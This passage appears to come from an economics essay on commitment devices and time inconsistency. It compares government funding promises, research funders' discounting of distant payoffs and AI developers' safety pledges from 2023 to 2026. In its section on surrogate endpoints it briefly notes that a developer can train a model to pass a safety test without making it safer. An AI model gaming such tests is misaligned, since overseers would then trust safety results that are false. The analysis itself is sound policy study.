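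The government in this example changes its mind because the promise has already had its effect. Nobody is impatient, and the problem would arise even with a constant discount rate. A government could face a similar temptation if it promised to buy AI systems only from developers with expensive safeguards. Once several developers had built the safeguards, it could drop the requirement and choose from a wider range of cheaper products.

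Hepburn and colleagues suggest letting an environmental policymaker who cares more about emissions than ministers do set the tax. Companies would then expect the tax to last and would invest. But a government able to cut a tax can usually also abolish the body that sets it. Delegation therefore still allows a reversal, but forces the government to do it openly and through legislation.

The Bank of England has set British interest rates independently since 1997. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from its target, the Bank's governor must explain why in a public letter to the finance minister. In response to inflation that reached 11.1% in 2022, the Bank raised its main rate from 0.1% to 5.25% in less than two years. This hurt borrowers and the government, but ministers did not take the power back. The government had also benefited from the arrangement early on, as its borrowing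 costs fell within days of the 1997 announcement.

Governments have rarely delegated climate policy so strongly. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012, and a new government that had campaigned against it abolished it in 2014, so investors who had expected this were right to hold back. Britain's 2008 Climate Change Act sets legally binding limits on emissions about twelve years in advance, but Parliament decides them and an independent committee only advises. Britain met the first three limits, which covered 2008 to 2022, partly because a recession and the decline of coal made them easier to meet.

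The British limits do let outsiders challenge the government in court. Campaigners persuaded the High Court in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting later limits were inadequate, and ministers had to write new ones. The court could order a better plan but could not cut emissions itself, much as the American courts could award damages but not remove the waste. In 2025 the Conservative Party, which had strengthened the long-term target when in government in 2019, promised to repeal the Act.

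### What the lasting devices have in common

| Device | How a government breaks it | Who can seek redress | Who benefits in the first years | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU fiscal rules | By borrowing too much | Other governments | Few people | Met slightly more than half the time, 1998 to 2021 |
| BioShield money without a contract | By passing a law | Nobody | Few people | $2.3 billion moved or cancelled |
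| BioShield contracts | By defaulting | Drug companies | Drug companies | Largely kept |
| Prevention and Public Health Fund | By passing a law | Nobody | Health agencies | 53% of the original schedule paid |
| Nuclear waste contracts | By doing nothing | Electricity companies | Few people | Service 28 years late |
| Norway's spending guideline | By a vote in parliament | Nobody | Taxpayers and users of public services | Largely kept since 2001 |
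| Vaccine commitment | By defaulting | The World Bank and manufacturers | Manufacturers and children | Kept |
| Bank of England independence | By passing a law | Nobody, though investors may react | The government as a borrower | Kept since 1997 |
| British climate limits | By missing them or repealing the Act | Campaigners, in court | Few people | First three met |

An outside party with an enforceable claim helps a commitment hold, as the two halves of the BioShield reserve show, but Norway manages without one, and the nuclear companies' claims did not get the waste moved. A claim works best when honouring it requires only a payment. A contract can protect ten years of promised funding for an independent AI testing laboratory, but if a government promises that AI systems will be safe by a certain date, a court can do little except award damages when it fails. The penalty should also come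 quickly and out of the budget of whoever makes the decision.

Making breaches visible does less to enforce a commitment than one might expect. The nuclear waste is plainly still there, and the EU publishes its members' deficits. Publicity has more effect when someone reacts quickly, as investors do when a central bank loses its independence. Escape clauses also need monitoring. Norway's flexible limit and the Bank of England's letter allowed for emergencies without ending the commitment, whereas EU governments used up the permitted margin even in ordinary years.

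Early benefits seem to me the most useful feature, because they reduce the temptation to postpone instead of punishing delay afterwards. The Prevention and Public Health Fund is a partial exception, since health agencies received money from the beginning and still lost almost half of what the law had promised them. Those early payments may, however, be why the fund survived at all. An AI safety programme could do the same by producing some results that ministers can use within a year or two, such as tests of models that government departments want to buy.

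These comparisons have a serious weakness because governments choose their own devices. Norway had capable institutions and broad agreement about its oil wealth before it adopted a guideline, and the EU countries that comply most tend to have low debts. Some devices may have lasted because the governments would have behaved the same way without them. BioShield has a similar problem, since officials signed contracts for the products closest to being ready and left the rest of the money exposed. The Italian towns are the only case here that nearly separates a rule's effect from the character of the government under it.

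Even so, a commitment device can help a government that already wants to do the right thing, because that wish may fade. Congress created the BioShield reserve within three years of the 2001 attacks and diverted almost nothing from it for the first five years. By the time Congress began moving large sums elsewhere, officials had promised much of the money to companies.

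## How research funders value distant payoffs

Protected funds and signed contracts can keep money in place, but funders still have to choose which projects to support. Research is a good place to look for impatience because some projects pay off within months and others take decades. Companies, public agencies and foundations all have to choose between quick and slow projects, and economists have studied which ones they turn down.

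### Cancer drugs and the length of a trial

In the five years to 2015, American regulators approved eight new lung cancer drugs, all for the most advanced form of the disease. One of them, Avastin, raised typical survival from 10.3 months to 12.3. Regulators had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) asked whether companies neglect drugs for prevention and early treatment because such drugs take so long to test.

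A company must usually show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer when patients have longer to live. For example, a biotechnology company sponsored a three-year trial, published in 2011, of a drug for men whose prostate cancer had spread. The government's National Cancer Institute paid for a trial of a treatment for early prostate cancer, published the same year, which took 18 years.

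Budish and colleagues matched the trials in a national register from 1973 to 2011 with the survival rates of the patients who could enrol:

| Stage of cancer | Patients alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Spread to distant organs | about 10% | 11,923 |
| Spread nearby | about 50% | 10,404 |
| Not spread | about 70% | 6,083 |

Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Among cancers grouped by type and stage, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

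Blood cancers help test whether early cancers get fewer trials because scientists have fewer good ideas for treating them. Regulators accept evidence that a leukaemia drug has cleared the cancer from the blood and bone marrow, which takes much less time than waiting to see how long patients live. This kind of stand-in for the outcome people care about is called a surrogate endpoint. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number of trials did not fall as survival rose. Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as the others, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are just easier to study. Budish and colleagues estimate that cutting the wait by a year raises research by between 7% and 23%.

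They also estimated how much life patients lost because of the longer waits. If survival for other cancers had improved as much as it did for blood cancers, the average patient diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 1.07 years of life, or 890,000 years in total for all Americans diagnosed that year. Valued at $100,000 per year of life, the loss is $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion. Not all of this loss is evidence of bad decisions, since even a government that did not discount the future would rather finish a trial sooner.

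Comparing public and private funding comes closer to showing a distortion. When survival is 10 percentage points higher, the number of publicly funded trials falls by 8.6%, and the number of privately funded trials falls by 4.4 percentage points more. Public officials may be more patient, or they may be filling gaps that companies leave. Public money also paid for essentially all the trials that lasted more than 20 years. Regulators had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, and each relied on either a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial.

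### Impatience or the patent clock

Companies may avoid long trials because they discount heavily, but the patent system gives them another reason. An American patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing, and drug companies file before they start testing on people, so each extra year of trials shortens their monopoly by a year.

Budish and colleagues combine both causes in one formula. Let δ be society's yearly discount factor, and let ηδ be the company's, where η is below 1 if the company is more impatient than society. If the trial takes t years and the patent lasts T years, the company's monopoly covers this share of the drug's discounted useful life:

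(1 − δ)/(1 − ηδ) × (η^t − η^T δ^(T − t)).

The table applies the formula with δ = 0.95. The first column of results assumes a 20-year patent and a company as patient as society. The second assumes a patent that never expires and a company with η = 0.95, an invented figure.

| Length of trial | Patent clock only | Extra impatience only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 58% | 44% |
| 8 years | 46% | 34% |
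| 18 years | 10% | 20% |

Lengthening a trial from three years to eight reduces the company's share by just over a fifth, whether the cause is impatience or the patent clock. For an 18-year trial, the patent clock reduces the share much more than impatience does. Private trials of more than 20 years would be unprofitable even for a perfectly patient company, so their absence is not evidence of impatience. Budish and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which cause matters more.

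Other evidence does suggest that companies discount heavily. James Poterba and Lawrence Summers surveyed the heads of large American companies in the early 1990s and found that they required an average return of 12.2% a year after inflation, well above what shareholders typically earned. At that rate a benefit due in ten years has a weight of 0.32, against 0.74 at the new British rate of 3%. But discounting at a constant rate, however high, does not by itself lead a company to break a promise.

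The patent clock probably matters little for AI safety research, because most of that research's value doesn't depend on patents. Surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements used to predict a later outcome, matter more. If a week-long test could reliably predict whether an AI system will behave safely for years, funders would see results sooner and might pay for more research. But somebody has to establish that the test predicts the outcome, and a developer can train a model to pass a test without making it safer. In heart disease research, the Framingham Heart Study, which the American government funded for decades, established that high blood pressure and cholesterol predict the disease, and companies could then test drugs against those measurements. No single company had much reason to pay for the study, because all of them benefited from it.

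### Quarterly targets and stock-market listings

Some research cuts look more like preference reversals. A company might approve a research budget in January and cut it in December, when the bill is due and profits are about to fall short of a forecast. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 American finance executives for a 2005 study. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even at a small cost to the company's value.

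Stephen Terry (2023) looked for the same behaviour in company accounts by comparing companies that just met stock analysts' profit forecasts with those that just missed them. The two groups should be nearly identical, but research spending grew more slowly at the companies that just met the forecast, as it would if managers had cut research to meet it. Terry estimates that this pressure slows economic growth by at most about a tenth of a percentage point a year, which adds up to a large loss over decades.

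These cuts do not clearly show time inconsistency. Managers may be responding to new information when profits disappoint, and those who would lose pay for missing a target may cut research without being impatient themselves. In Terry's model, targets also restrain managers who would otherwise spend too freely, so the targets may benefit shareholders while harming the wider economy.

A stock-market listing exposes a company to this pressure. Shai Bernstein (2015) compared American companies that completed a listing with others that applied and then withdrew. Because companies choose whether to withdraw, he used falls in the stock market just after the application, which make withdrawal more likely whatever the quality of a company's research. Companies that listed produced patents with roughly 40% fewer citations. Many of their best inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive.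 The companies also hired new inventors and bought more inventions from outside. As Budish and colleagues point out, Bernstein had no direct measure of how long the projects took to reach the market, so the decline in quality does not necessarily mean that the companies had shorter horizons.

Mowshowitz (2026) noted in October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had filed to list its shares. The filing describes the company as "first and foremost a research lab", according to Gan. After a listing, analysts will publish forecasts of its profits, and managers can cut safety research without customers noticing that quarter. Bernstein's results suggest watching both the safety budget and whether experienced safety researchers leave. However, most of the companies he studied were far smaller than Anthropic, and a listing also raises money that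 could pay for more research of every kind.

### Grants that allow early failure

A funder can encourage slow research by promising not to judge it too soon. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, supported scientists for five years, reviewed them leniently the first time, and let them change direction. The government's National Institutes of Health typically funded a specific project for three to five years and expected results before renewing the grant.

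"Incentives and Creativity" (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly successful winners of early-career prizes who relied on NIH grants. It estimated that Hughes funding led scientists to publish 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. Both effects make sense if scientists with more time take more risks. But the Hughes scientists also received more money and prestige, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from the longer horizon.

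Reviewers can work against slow or unusual research even when the funder wants it. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned medical research proposals to 142 expert reviewers, who gave highly novel proposals lower scores. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) found that papers combining unusual sources were more likely to become highly cited in the long run, but not in their first few years. A funder that measured success by citations after three years would therefore favour conventional work, even if its officials cared about the distant future.

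Public research has high returns, but they take years to arrive. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens (2023) studied changes in American research budgets since the Second World War that had little to do with the state of the economy. Increases in civilian research spending raised business productivity only after about eight years or more. They estimate a return of between 150% and 300%, which means that an extra dollar in the stock of public research adds between $1.50 and $3 a year to output. Even at the lower figure, with a ten-year wait and a discount rate of 7%, the first two years of extra output would repay the dollar. No official discount rate would justify leaving such research unfunded. Ministers still have reasons to hold back, because the benefit goes to the whole economy and arrives two or three elections later.

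Britain tried to protect slow research by law when it created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2022. The law allows the agency to give particular weight to research with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure. It also stops ministers from closing the agency by their own order for ten years. The government started ARIA with £800 million. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began with £59 million for research into mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely.

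The ten-year term protects the agency's existence but not its budget. A later government could leave ARIA open and give it very little money, and Parliament could repeal the law. The Hughes institute is better able to wait for results because its own investments fund it. Its scientists depend on the patience of its trustees, who do not have to ask a finance ministry for money each year.

### Who pays for AI safety research

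Estimates of total spending on AI safety research are rough. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, put the world total at less than $400 million a year. He took Stephen McAleese's estimate of $176 million for foundations, companies and universities, added $100 million for government AI safety institutes, and allowed a generous margin for error. That ceiling was about 0.0004% of world output and 0.3% of what venture capitalists invested in AI start-ups in 2024.

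The largest foundation funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single round that year. Most of its money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and its grants usually last a few years at most. It does not face elections, but in 2024 the couple's foundation withdrew from several other fields it had supported. A researcher who depends on one donor can lose funding when the donor's priorities change, even if the donor is very patient.

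Fox proposed that 11 countries with AI safety institutes put 1% of their public research spending into a shared fund. If those countries spend about 3% of GDP on research and governments pay for a fifth of it, the fund would receive $3.6 billion a year, nine times his upper bound for current spending. He thought research money was politically easier to obtain than regulation because it needs little public support and imposes few costs on companies. He may be right, but funding without strong defenders is easy to cut, as happened with the Prevention and Public Health Fund.

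### One week of computing power

The best recent figure for companies comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July. AI-led research and development used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

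The estimate covers a single week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. If safety researchers use the same amount of compute every week, their share will fall while the company trains a large model and rise afterward. Deciding which work counts as safety is also hard when the same research makes a model more capable.

The share may also understate how hard the company works on safety. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A company could have a quarter of its researchers working on safety and still use only a small part of its compute for that work.

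We can roughly convert this share into money using Gan's reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier, and paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending. If all the rest was research, 6% of it would be between $800 million and $1 billion a year. If half of the rest went to free users and the company's own operations, it would be between $400 million and $500 million. Either way, Anthropic's safety compute in 2026 may have cost as much as Fox's ceiling for the whole world in early 2025, although the two estimates do not count the same things.

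The amount is small, about 4% of the company's total compute if all the compute not sold to customers went to research. That is a little below the 5% that Gan assumed in modelling a laboratory at full speed. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

No other leading developer has published a comparable measurement of its compute. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% applied only to the compute it had secured by then, over four years, so it cannot be compared with a share of one week's research. One attempt to compare developers, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, uses publications instead, with an AI model judging from each title whether the work concerned safety. *safety blogs*, another version of the study, lists 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. According to the study,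 DeepMind's count should not be compared directly with the others, because adding a paper to an index is different from putting a post on a company's front page. Counting titles also gives a short note the same weight as a year of expensive experiments.

Better figures could come from measuring compute, which Anthropic calls "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An outside auditor could check a developer's total compute more easily than its division between safety and other research. Measuring that division repeatedly over a year, with the same definitions, would show whether a developer cuts its safety share when a rival releases a new model or when it is about to report its profits.

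### What a refusal reveals

A funder that cares only about its own gain will pay for a project if

D × c × p × R > 1,

where D is the discount factor for the wait, c is the share of the benefit that the funder receives, p is the chance of success, and R is the benefit per dollar if the project succeeds. An outsider who sees the funder refuse learns only that the product is too small.

In Jones's baseline, the first dollar of safety spending returns 4.2 dollars to society after ten years. A funder who received the whole benefit would spend nothing only if it discounted the future at more than about 17% a year. A funder as patient as Jones assumed would also spend nothing if it received less than 24% of the benefit, or if it thought the spending was a quarter as likely to work. Past studies cited by Budish and colleagues found that drug companies capture only 2% to 20% of the value of their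 inventions. If AI developers capture a similar share of the value of safety, this alone would explain a refusal to invest, even by a patient developer.

How Anthropic divides its compute is also evidence against general impatience. According to its filing, demand for compute has usually exceeded what it had available, so it could have sold more to customers. Instead, it kept most of its compute for other purposes, mainly building future models. Gan infers that the company values research compute more than the revenue it gives up, partly because it wants to stay ahead of its rivals. A strongly present-biased company would be more likely to take the revenue.

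Present bias also does little to explain how a company divides a research budget. A processor costs the same this month whether it runs a safety experiment or trains a stronger model, and the benefits of both come later, so the present-bias factor β cancels when the two are compared. Steep long-term discounting could still favour capability research if its benefits come sooner. But capability research also brings in revenue that the company keeps, and its results are easier to measure, so one would expect even a patient company to spend only a small share on safety if it counts mainly its own gains.

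To isolate the effect of time, researchers need two projects that differ only in how long they take. The comparison between blood cancers and other cancers comes close, and nobody seems to have made a similar one for AI safety. Even the cancer study shows at most how heavily funders discount distant payoffs, not whether they keep their promises.

### Whether to spend now or later

A patient foundation may still delay spending because invested money grows. Whether it should wait depends on how quickly good opportunities disappear. Suppose a foundation can earn 7% a year, and there is an even chance that the most dangerous period for AI will end within two years, after which its money will come too late to help. If it waits a year, each $100 will grow to $107, but there is a 29% chance that it will be too late, so the expected value is about $76. Waiting is better only if a dollar will buy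 at least 32% more safety next year than now. If the even chance is over five years instead of two, the required improvement is 7%.

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer (2022) built a much fuller model of this choice, with uncertain dates for advanced AI and diminishing returns to spending. They concluded that funders concerned about AI risk should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time, those funders were spending at most 3%. Forecasters have since moved the expected dates for advanced AI closer, which strengthens the case for spending early.

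Philip Trammell argues that a funder that is more patient than the others supporting a cause can do better by investing its money until they have spent most of theirs, because giving now may lead them to give less. The argument suits problems that last for decades or centuries, but it is much weaker if the important period is about to begin. Governments and companies also spend little on AI safety, so a patient funder would displace less money there.

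The better argument for waiting is that safety research may soon become much more productive. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If AI systems could do safety research equally well, a dollar might easily buy 32% more of it next year. But the same systems would also speed up capability research and bring the dangerous period closer. Money spent now can train researchers and develop tests that will make later work more productive, so a foundation can reasonably spend much of its money early and keep some for when the tools improve. How much it keeps should depend on evidence about those tools. Otherwise, a naive funder could give the same reason for waiting every year, as the agency with the ten-year programme did.

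## Safety commitments by AI developers since 2023

AI developers have promised to spend part of their computing power on safety and to hold back models that become too dangerous. Nearly all of these promises date from 2023 or later, and companies have already missed or rewritten many of them. If present bias is the cause, a company would be expected to back out when the time comes to keep its promise, while still promising to do so later. A company responding to rivalry would instead back out when competitors get close, and offer to keep the promise if they do the same.

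### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date to this work over the next four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. People familiar with the team told Fortune that month that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors and that it never received anything close to the promised amount.

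Nobody had settled how to count the 20% in OpenAI's compute pledge. According to Fortune, it could have meant an equal amount each year, or one or two percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the pledge as at least 20% of the company's computing resources for safety work of every kind. OpenAI told US senators that it had never meant the compute to go to only one team.

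Altman's version, a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, is far larger than the original, a fifth of its 2023 capacity. The company's computing capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. If it keeps tripling until the four years end in July 2027, a fifth of the 2023 capacity, running the whole time, would be 11% of the company's compute in the first year, 0.4% in the fourth and 1.1% overall. Altman's version would provide 18 times as much compute over the four years.

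The falling share also gave OpenAI a reason to wait. It could have given the team nothing for three and a half years and then delivered the original amount in the last six months, using 2.6% of the compute it had by then. A planner who cared only about using the smallest share of compute would choose that schedule even without present bias. The delay would be bad for safety, since in Gan's model early research protects against most of the danger still to come.

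This case looks more like a preference reversal than any other in the record. Altman ran the company both when it made the promise and when it refused the processors, the cost was immediate, and he continued to endorse keeping the promise later. However, the team had also lost its strongest defender, because Sutskever joined the board members who dismissed Altman in November 2023 and lost his influence when Altman returned. The promise was also worded too vaguely for an outsider to prove a breach.

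### Frameworks and their deadlines

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its most advanced models. It names the dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, that will lead the developer to add safeguards or hold a model back. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) points out that each company writes its own thresholds, judges its own compliance and can revise the rules whenever it likes. These promises resemble the BioShield money without a contract, because nobody outside the company has a claim to what was promised.

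At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google already had one and updated it before the Paris summit. Meta published its first a week before the deadline. xAI published a draft that covered only future models and promised a final version within three months. The final version came out on 20 August 2025, more than three months late.

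Two signatories, Mistral of France and Z.ai of China (which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu), still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology and publishes the index twice a year.

Companies have also released models before finishing the safety documentation. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without the safety report it had promised for important new models. It called the release experimental and published a short report about three weeks later. Publishing on time would have required some staff work and possibly a slower launch in a month when rivals were also launching. Google never disputed that it owed the report, and xAI never disputed that it owed its framework. Both companies behaved like the naive agency that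 always plans to start next year, except that they did eventually act.

### A clause about rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may now relax its own requirements. It must first acknowledge this publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The old rules were not placing any particular burden on OpenAI when it added the clause. That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days.

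An escape clause can make a promise more credible, since a company is more likely to keep a promise that allows for the worst case. Requiring the company to announce any use of the clause also makes it harder to abuse. The weakness of OpenAI's clause is that it judges a release by how much it adds to the existing risk. If five developers each release a system with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the fifth can truthfully argue that it adds only 1.8 percentage points, but together the five create a risk of 9.6%.

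Other developers have adopted similar reasoning. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that strict application of the frameworks at all of them "is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". If every framework has such an exception, one careless release could lead several developers to apply theirs less strictly at once. Rivals can also learn from published exceptions what to expect, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model those expectations can be enough to start a race.

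### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 ranked models by AI Safety Levels, based on laboratory biosafety levels. The company committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with their abilities. The pledge required little of the company at first. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted small lapses, including finishing a set of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

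Anthropic's safety commitments became harder to keep in May 2025, when it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make chemical or biological weapons. It released the model with level 3 safeguards, as it had promised. These include filters that use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. About a week earlier, Anthropic had made the promise slightly easier to keep by narrowing its level 3 security standard, which no longer required it to protect the model's files against some sophisticated insiders.

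Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, removed the company's pledge to pause AI development even if its competitors did not. Anthropic will now consider a pause depending on what its competitors do. The new version also replaced many firm commitments with public goals, and it separates the safeguards Anthropic will apply itself from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry.

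The new version is stricter in other ways. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing its models with competitors' models, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. The trust has no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors. These rules were still in place in version 3.2, from April, and Anthropic has since revised the policy again.

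Anthropic said it made the change because its tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and because governments had not followed its example with rules of their own. It also said that one company could not achieve some of the security it had promised for the higher levels. Foxxe Labs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* quotes Anthropic's further argument that pausing while "less careful actors plowed ahead" could make the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

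Of the reasons Anthropic gave, the imprecise tests count as new information and the competitors as rivalry. The security requirement resembles the promise that Gan's regulator cannot keep, however patient it is. A company would rather give any of these reasons than admit impatience, so Anthropic's explanation does not settle whether it was impatient. Its actions are more informative. A naive present-biased company would have promised to pause alone at some later date, whereas Anthropic withdrew the promise for every date.

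The law may also have contributed. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic has put its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

Two days after version 3.0, Anthropic kept a different promise, with serious and immediate consequences. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use of Claude, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost the contract, and within about a week the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered commanders to remove its products within 180 days. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks two days after the refusal.

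Present bias and rivalry should both have pushed Anthropic to give way to the Pentagon on its red lines. These were easier to hold than the pause pledge because they are prohibitions anyone can understand and the loss was limited to one group of customers, whereas the company could lose its place among the leading developers during a long pause.

Other companies had already loosened or dropped their military restrictions. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses in January 2024, Meta made an exception for American defence agencies that November, and Google dropped its 2018 pledge against weapons work in February 2025. OpenAI and Google each won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Both had changed their policies before the contracts were offered, so these were not last-minute reversals, though the companies may well have expected the contracts.

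### An outside review and its limits

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index compares these changes in the most detail. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

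No company scored above a C+ overall. Only five had published a framework of their own:

| Company | Latest framework in June 2026 | Grade for framework | What reviewers said about holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026 | B- | Replaced a pledge to pause alone with one that depends on competitors |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | C+ | Can adjust its requirements in response to competitors |
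| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | C | In effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments |
| Meta | April 2026 | C- | Retreated from its pause commitments |
| xAI | August 2025 | D | Has thresholds that do not bind its release decisions |

Four of the five companies had therefore weakened a promise to stop, and the fifth had hardly made one. The reviewers blamed Anthropic in particular for undermining frameworks "across the board", although they also gave it the highest grade. They graded the quality of each policy as a whole, so a company that broke a good promise could score higher than one that kept a poor promise.

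The institute acknowledges that it relies on public information and has to assume that companies report truthfully. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Readers can still check the main finding without trusting the panel by comparing the old frameworks with the new ones.

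Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models for anyone to download. It said that its customers can build in whatever controls they need, and that having a few companies decide privately what is safe is itself a risk. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said that more than half of the companies had completed the survey, although few had wanted to take part at first. He took this as a sign that they care.

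Other studies have found gaps between promises and conduct. The institute's previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reached that conclusion about eight companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the American government from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

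Wang and colleagues could count only what companies had disclosed. A company with excellent security scores zero if it keeps its measures private, which it has good reasons to do. The low scores therefore show that outsiders cannot verify the promise, not that companies broke it.

### The pacing statements of 2026

In 2026, developers began to talk about slowing down together. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already said he would support one. According to the Future of Life Institute, every endorsement applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the endorsers said what would start or end a pause.

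In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop ways of pacing AI research. OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace progress "at some point in the future", according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Supporting restraint at an unspecified later date requires no sacrifice now, and a naive present-biased company would be expected to do it. A patient company would also do so if it thought the dangerous period had not yet begun.

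In September, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea for the body to an essay by Hassabis, who wanted something like the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Six companies also signed a White House accord, which is only "morally binding" according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

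Two developers then gave outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations, including METR. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Neither arrangement forces a company to keep a promise, but a company will find it much harder to quietly deny its safety team processors if evaluators are working inside it.

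On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment first. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

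Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

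*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. The effect is small because smaller-scale research and all the work of Anthropic's rivals continue during the delay. Anthropic can still lose six weeks relative to those rivals. The security work may be worth more than the delay, since a stolen model could spread to people with no safeguards.

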